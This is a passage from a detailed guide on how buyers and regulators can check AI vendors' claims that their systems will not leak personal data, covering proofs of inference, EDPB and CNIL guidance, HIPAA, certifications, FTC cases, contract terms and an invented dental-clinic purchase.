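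The model covered by the vendor's proof also differs slightly from the usual one. Ordinary services use arithmetic whose rounding can depend on how many requests the server is handling, so the same calculation can give different results. Solberg therefore converts the model to one that uses only whole numbers. The converted model's most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A leak test of the original model would not show how often the converted one leaks, so the clinic should test the version that the vendor's proof covers.

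Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable is therefore suitable for open models but not for most commercial ones. FlashProve avoids this problem, but it doesn't check the random choice of tokens that most chat services use, and an answer that the vendor cut short still passes verification.

A proof shows only that the model produced the answer, not whether a filter checked the text afterwards, so it can be valid even if the answer contains Dana Whitlock's phone number. The first version of Song's system leaves out separate filters, but a vendor could publish a commitment to the filter's weights and prove the filter's output in the same way.

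### Checking part of the calculation

Vendors can reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of the calculations. Song's FlashProve-Next does this for a service's ordinary arithmetic, so the vendor doesn't have to convert the model. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that k random checks catch it is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

The proof works well against a vendor that runs a different model throughout. But with the default settings, it passes even if just under half the work or half the tokens are wrong. A phone number might take up four tokens of a 200-token answer, or 2%, so the proof could not rule out that the vendor's software had inserted it. Lowering the error limit to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much computation and would still not catch those four tokens.

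*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks each calculation along a random path from the model's output back to its input, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In the experiments, the method always detected a model that behaved very differently from the advertised one, but it is not guaranteed to detect small changes. It might therefore miss a little further training, which can restore names that a model had unlearned. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks a random selection of a model's layers. Its largest test, on a model with 70 billion parameters, was a single run.

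An auditor who has the weights can use simpler methods. With *TOPLOC*, the vendor saves a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. The auditor repeats the calculation and compares the results. In the developers' tests, this detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. Activation-DiFR, a similar method listed by the research programme MATS, can detect four-bit compression almost perfectly from two tokens. These methods would suit a vendor that won't publish its weights but will show them to one auditor.

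### Proving what the enforcement code does

Attestation identifies the program that enforces a restriction, but it doesn't show that the program works. A mathematical proof can show this for every input, though such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

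AI may make such proofs much cheaper. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an article from the verification company Galois, argues that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of the work, which would also make it faster and easier for non-experts. It cites AI systems that have helped solve long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and have translated prize-winning proofs into Lean. These examples come from mathematics, so they are only indirect evidence about proofs of working software.

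If the cost does fall, vendors could afford to prove the properties that matter for an output restriction. The clinic's vendor, for example, might prove that every message to a patient passes through the filter, and that the program withholds the message if the filter crashes. This program could be far smaller than an operating system, and Bhat and colleagues have already proved that a checker for constrained decoding is correct. The filter would still make mistakes, because a proof about the surrounding program can't make it recognise every name.

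The proof also has to apply to the program that the hardware measures, because otherwise the vendor could prove one program correct and run another. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* recommends that anyone be able to rebuild the software from the audited source code and get exactly the same file. The clinic can then compare that file's hash with the measurement in the attestation.

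## What to ask of a vendor, and what regulators accept as proof

Few buyers have the access or budget to test a service in all the ways researchers do, so they have to decide what evidence to accept from the vendor. European data protection authorities have published the most detailed guidance on this. They need such guidance because the GDPR does not apply to a model if nobody can realistically get personal data out of it, and a vendor that claims this exemption has to justify it.

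### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data still counts as containing it. That December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, the Board replied that regulators have to decide case by case.

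For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that someone will extract the personal data of anyone in the training set directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that someone will obtain it by asking questions, on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. They may therefore expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use.

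The EDPB sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but the condition applies to each person, so a low average leak rate is not enough. If a model has memorised Dana Whitlock's number from forty copies of a newsletter, it fails the condition, even if a million other people's numbers are safe.

Regulators should look at how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and what tests it ran. The documentation should state who tested the model, when, how and how extensively, and what they found. Passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. The EDPB also notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may make it harder to get data by querying the model without making it harder to extract data from the weights.

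If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the developer's measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A buyer can also reasonably treat missing evidence as a reason to doubt the vendor's claims.

Under the Opinion, a company that deploys another developer's model has its own duty to check whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data, for example by asking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation.

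### The French regulator's procedure

France's data protection authority, CNIL, turned the Opinion into a working method in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, published in English in January 2026.

The developer first looks for signs that the model may have memorised personal data:

- The training data contains names, addresses, exact birth dates or other identifying details.
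- It contains rare cases or duplicates.
- The model has many parameters for the amount of training data, or fits that data too closely.
- Training used no method with a privacy guarantee, such as differential privacy.
- The developer fine-tuned the model on personal data.
- The model's purpose is to generate text or other content that resembles its training data.
- Researchers or journalists have reported successful attacks on similar models.

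One sign can be enough to require attack tests. In one of CNIL's examples, a model predicts lung cancer from patients' location and habits, and some areas have very few patients. Those small numbers alone make tests necessary, because an attacker might use the model's predictions to find out whether one of those patients has cancer. Tests may still be needed when none of the signs are present.

The developer then attacks the model, starting with the easiest methods. CNIL describes a hospital that trains a model on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports in which codes replace patients' names. Simple questions extract personal data from the public text but none from the reports. The hospital can stop there and assume that the reports are as easy to extract as the public text, or it can test this with stronger attacks. The result affects which safeguards the hospital needs, since leaked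 medical reports would do more harm than text that was already public.

If a model is not anonymous, a vendor can still try to build a system around it from which nobody can realistically extract personal data. The vendor must prevent users from reaching or reconstructing the model itself, and can add access limits, changes to the model's outputs, and monitoring for attacks. CNIL gave robust filters as an example when it announced this approach in July 2025 (CNIL, 2025).

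A vendor whose claim depends on a filter must run attack tests on the complete system and document the results. Without those results, the claim would not satisfy CNIL. CNIL also recommends that the vendor share or publish enough documentation for users to verify the claim, which is a useful standard for buyers anywhere.

CNIL wants vendors to repeat the analysis as attacks improve. If someone extracts personal data from the model, the vendor may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours, and CNIL can require the vendor to retrain or withdraw the model. A vendor is not necessarily at fault if its analysis was thorough and nobody could have foreseen the attack.

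The method's main weakness is that vendors run the tests themselves and CNIL sets no minimum number of tests and no pass mark. A vendor could send 200 prompts, find no leaks and call the risk insignificant, although the leak rate could be as high as 1.5% by the 3/n rule. In a project called PANAME, CNIL and several French partners are developing a software library to help assess whether a model processes personal data. Shared tools could at least make vendors' results easier to compare.

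### Disagreement among regulators, and changes to EU law

Before the Opinion, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark had held that language models contain no personal data. On that view, people have no right to have their data deleted from a model, though they still have rights over its outputs.

In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Tilburg University law professor Lokke Moerel argues that regulators put too much weight on rights over training data. Removing a document from the training set does not change existing models, and may not change the next model's outputs. She would prefer developers to remove private individuals' data before training and block it in outputs.

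Moerel is right that a person harmed by a chatbot's answer gains little from a deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. She also writes that most chatbot providers already have safeguards that keep private people's data out of answers, but Futurism's test of Grok shows that buyers can't count on this. Output controls also do nothing once a developer has published the weights. The legal dispute over whether weights "contain" personal data matters less to a buyer than it seems, because an answer that contains Whitlock's number discloses her personal data either way.

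The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published in draft in July, address a related claim, that data is anonymous because the vendor cannot tell whose it is. Under the draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. If a hospital sends coded records to an independent research institute, they count as personal data for the institute only if it could identify the patients. But a company that processes data on a customer's behalf must judge from the customer's position whether the data is personal. A vendor acting on a European clinic's instructions is therefore still handling personal data when it receives [PERSON_1] in place of a patient's name, because the clinic knows who [PERSON_1] is. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

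The EU is also revising the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymised data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. At that point the European Parliament had not agreed its own position, so the GDPR was unchanged. The privacy organisation noyb, which filed the complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, objects to other parts of the member states' position, which it calls "massive loopholes for AI" in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation” of Europeans for AI companies* (2026).

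### The US rules on health data

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, has two tests for showing that records no longer identify patients. Its privacy rule does not restrict the use of records that pass either test.

Under the first method, an organisation removes 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, most geographic details smaller than a state, and all dates related to the patient except the year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. A record could contain none of the 18 identifiers and still fail this condition if it describes a patient as the only woman who has captained the city's fireboat.

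Under the second method, a statistical expert determines that the risk of identification is very small, considering who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain. The expert must document the methods and results. This method is closer to the European approach, and like that approach it sets no numerical limit on the risk.

Both methods apply to data before an organisation uses or shares it, and neither requires anyone to test a model's output. An expert could choose to attack a model trained on the records, but the rule does not require it. A vendor can therefore truthfully say that it trained its model on de-identified records without having tested whether the model helps people identify patients. Wen and Li's interviews showed that masking names may not prevent such identification.

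De-identification also does nothing for a booking assistant, which needs the patient's name and the date of the appointment to do its job.

### What certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a vendor, auditors check that it has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The certificate covers a stated part of the organisation, which may not include the product on offer. It can show that someone at the vendor is responsible for privacy, but auditors do not have to test the product with prompts.

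AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents released in 2025, involves testing products. Mindgard, a security company, says in its blog post *AIUC-1 Explained* that the tests cover more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios. LatticeFlow AI lists a requirement that qualified third parties test resistance to attacks. Fin, which sells customer service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the standard is updated every quarter.

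The evidence on personal data can be much weaker. AIUC-1 has a mandatory requirement to prevent personal data leaks, which vendors must meet every 12 months. For the requirement's core technical control, *Prevent PII leakage* on myctrl.tools lists a screenshot of filtering code as typical evidence. A screenshot can show that a filter exists, but not how much it misses or whether it is switched on for a particular customer.

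Even the 5,000 scenarios could not confirm a limit as strict as the dental clinic's one in 100,000. If all of them had tested for leaks and none had occurred, the 95% upper confidence bound on the leak rate would be 0.06%, or 60 times that limit. But the scenarios cover six areas of risk, not just leaks, and because they are attacks, they do not measure the leak rate in ordinary use. A buyer should ask for the test report and count the scenarios that tried to extract personal data.

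UL Solutions, a product testing company, verifies marketing claims about AI and privacy. Its staff first check whether the documents are complete and consistent, then run the product to see where personal data goes. The program it describes covers AI that adapts to its user on a personal computer. The tests check whether data leaves that computer, so a product could pass and still show one user's data to another person at the same computer.

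| Form of proof | What someone checks | Does anyone test outputs? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EDPB Opinion | The developer's documents and test results | The developer does, and regulators assess the results |
| CNIL guide, for a system that relies on filters | Attacks on the complete system | Yes, always, but the vendor runs the tests |
| HIPAA list of identifiers | Whether the 18 types are gone from the data | No |
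| HIPAA expert determination | The risk of identifying someone from the data | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the company manages AI | No |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards, and how the agent responds to attacks | Yes, but not necessarily for every safeguard |
| UL claim verification | Documents and where data goes | Yes, for the specific claim |

### When a vendor's claim is false

In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. A claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to. Companies also need a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. A filter's benchmark score might support the claim "finds 98% of phone numbers in our tests", but not "cannot reveal phone numbers".

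In 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado for advertising that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text. Workado agreed to an order that bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence.

A Texas case is even closer to the clinic's situation. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in a 2024 settlement to explain how it defines and calculates such figures. The dispute concerned errors rather than leaks, but a claimed leak rate of one in 100,000 raises the same questions about what counts as a leak and how the vendor measured the rate.

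The FTC opened a broader inquiry in 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers marketing materials, details of privacy policies, and records of security incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency could use these to compare what the companies promised with what happened. The inquiry focuses on safety incidents, and the FTC has not announced any finding that either company made a false claim about personal data.

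Government action may come too late to help a buyer and may not compensate its losses. Any claim the buyer brings depends largely on the contract. Many standard contracts are written to replace anything the vendor said earlier, which can make a promise in a brochure hard to enforce.

### Questions to ask, in order

A buyer can't choose a suitable test before knowing how the vendor enforces the restriction, so the order of the questions matters.

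1. **What must not appear, where, and who must not receive it?** The answer should be a written restriction that covers logs and internal channels as well as answers.
2. **How could the data get into an answer?** The vendor should cover training text, fine-tuning, customer records, uploaded files, web search, stored memories and invention.
3. **What blocks each route?** If the vendor names a filter for answers and nothing for tool calls, the tool calls are unprotected.
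4. **Is each part of the claim a guarantee or a rate?** A guarantee needs a list of assumptions, and a rate needs a unit.
5. **Who tested it, and how?** The buyer needs the number of conversations, their languages, the attacks, the method of recognising leaks and that method's recall. The vendor should include the tests that failed.
6. **Is the tested version the one that runs?** The vendor could provide version numbers and hashes, or attestation for the parts it covers.
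7. **What happens after a leak?** Someone has to detect it, stop it, tell the buyer and test the fix.

The evidence to request depends on the answers to the third and fourth questions:

| The vendor's claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that is too weak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model refuses to give out personal data | Leak rates from varied, repeated prompts, including attacks | A few refusals in a demonstration |
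| A filter removes personal data | Recall and false alarms at the live setting on text like the buyer's, plus attacks on the whole system | One score on a synthetic benchmark |
| The system cannot write a certain format | The exact rule, a proof or thorough tests of the checker, and a list of the channels it controls | An instruction in the prompt |
| Training protects each person's data | ε, δ, the protected unit, the number of duplicates and an outside review of the code | The words "differential privacy" |
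| The model never trained on customers' data | Records of the training sources, a ban in the contract and tests with planted strings | The model's failure to recall a few records |
| The vendor deleted someone's data | Retraining without it, or removal of a separate part that held it | The model's refusal to discuss the person |
| Users can reach only their own records | A review of the access check, and attempts to reach planted records in other accounts | An instruction to keep records private |
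| The model's provider never receives real names | The share of documents in which the detector misses nothing, and a check of what leaves the buyer's network | A diagram that shows placeholders |

Some vendors will refuse to share details because attackers could use them. That concern is fair for a filter's exact wording or threshold, but a vendor can show those to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor has much less reason to withhold the number of tests and their results.

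### Terms for the contract

A contract can turn a vendor's marketing claim into an obligation and give the buyer a way to check it. It does not make a leak less likely by itself, and CNIL accepts legal restrictions only as an addition to technical measures.

- **The restriction.** The contract should contain the full written rule, the tolerated rate and the method of counting leaks, and state that this text takes priority over the vendor's general disclaimers.
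- **Test rights.** Many vendors' terms forbid attacks or large numbers of automated requests, so the buyer needs written permission to test, including through outside specialists. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* call for independent audits at least once a year and after significant changes, and tell auditors to look for records of independent attack tests.
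- **Notice of changes.** The vendor should give notice before it changes the model, its compression, the instructions, the filter or its threshold, the data sources or the output channels. Automatic updates and retraining have to count too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* tell auditors to check that a provider's audit policies cover both. The buyer should be able to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one.
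- **Logs.** The buyer needs records that show which version produced an answer, what data the system retrieved and what the filter did. The contract should also limit what these logs contain, who can read them and how long the vendor keeps them.
- **Incident reports.** The contract should set a deadline in hours. HIPAA gives a clinic's vendor up to 60 days after discovering a breach to notify the clinic, which is far too long for stopping a repeated leak. AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, suggested useful contents for incident reports in a submission to the Financial Stability Board, including the source of the failure, the time to detection, the affected configuration, and the correction and its retest.
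- **Remedies.** The buyer should be able to switch off the service at once, have the vendor pay for notifying the people affected, and leave without penalty if the vendor misses the agreed rate. Without a right to leave, a small discount could be the vendor's only cost for repeated leaks.

If the vendor handles patient data for a US clinic, HIPAA also requires a contract called a business associate agreement. The agreement limits how the vendor may use the data and requires the vendor to report breaches, but it doesn't set a maximum leak rate or require tests of a model's answers.

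### An invented purchase

The following case is invented. The dental clinic in Washington has three branches and handles about 40,000 chat conversations a year. A vendor offers it a booking assistant that, according to the brochure, "cannot reveal patient data". The clinic asks what this means, and the vendor's answers break the claim into several parts:

| Part of the claim | Mechanism | Kind of claim | What the clinic finds |
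| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model never trained on the patient file | The vendor left out the source | Guarantee, if the vendor's records are right | Patients' numbers could still be in public training text |
| Patients can reach only their own records | Access check before retrieval | Guarantee, if the check is correct | The search also covers scanned letters that carry no patient ID |
| Confirmations reveal nothing else | List of approved sentences | Guarantee for those messages | The dates come only from the logged-in patient's record |
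| Other answers contain no private details | Filter | Rate | The vendor has 98% recall on a synthetic benchmark and no results in Spanish |
| Logs | None | None | Support staff can read full conversations for 30 days |

The scanned letters are the most serious problem, because any patient's question could retrieve someone else's letter. The vendor removes them from the search, and an outside reviewer reads the access-check code. The clinic then plants random strings in the records of 300 invented patients and tries to retrieve each string from another patient's account. All 300 attempts fail, but that alone would show only that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed, so the clinic relies mainly on the code review.

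A patient's own record can also contain other people's data. A child's record lists both parents' addresses and phone numbers, and if the parents have separated, one may be hiding from the other. About 10% of the clinic's conversations concern such records. For these, the vendor relies on the filter to withhold other people's data, so the clinic needs to measure how often the filter fails.

The clinic tolerates one leak from the patient file per 100,000 conversations, which at its volume means an average of one every two and a half years. Since only 10% of conversations can leak in this way, the rate among them must be below one in 10,000. The clinic searches the answers for known invented values, runs a second detector and has people read a sample. It estimates that these checks together find 90% of leaks. The number of clean conversations it needs is therefore:

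n = 3 / (0.9 × 0.0001) ≈ 33,300

The vendor runs 33,400 varied conversations in English and Spanish on a copy of the service with invented records. The clinic finds four leaks. In each, the assistant wrote the other parent's phone number in words, and the filter missed it. The clinic would expect three leaks if the true rate were exactly the tolerated rate, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

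The vendor offers to improve the filter and run a larger test. The clinic instead asks why the assistant receives the parents' numbers and addresses, since it doesn't need them to book an appointment. The vendor removes those fields from what the system retrieves. Other people's details can now appear only in short scheduling notes, such as "grandmother will collect him", which come up in about 1% of conversations. The leak rate in those conversations must be below one in 1,000, and showing this takes about 3,330 of them without a leak. A new test of 3,400, with new prompts, finds no leaks.

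Two specialists also spend a week each trying to extract other patients' data, and both fail. By the calculation for a small number of attackers, this result is consistent with up to 78% of similar specialists succeeding, so the clinic gives it little weight. The clinic trusts the access check more, which prevents the model from receiving other patients' records.

The clinic buys the assistant for appointments only, and only for patients who have logged in. It turns down a feature that uses the dentists' treatment notes to answer questions, because only the filter would protect other people's details in those notes, and the clinic has no evidence of how well the filter would do that. The vendor agrees to mask phone numbers and addresses in its logs, delete the logs after seven days and record who opens them. The contract replaces "cannot reveal patient data" with the written restriction and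 the tolerated rate. It also requires a new test after any change to the model, the filter or the retrieved fields. The vendor first refused to give notice of model updates, and agreed only when the clinic was ready to reject the deal.
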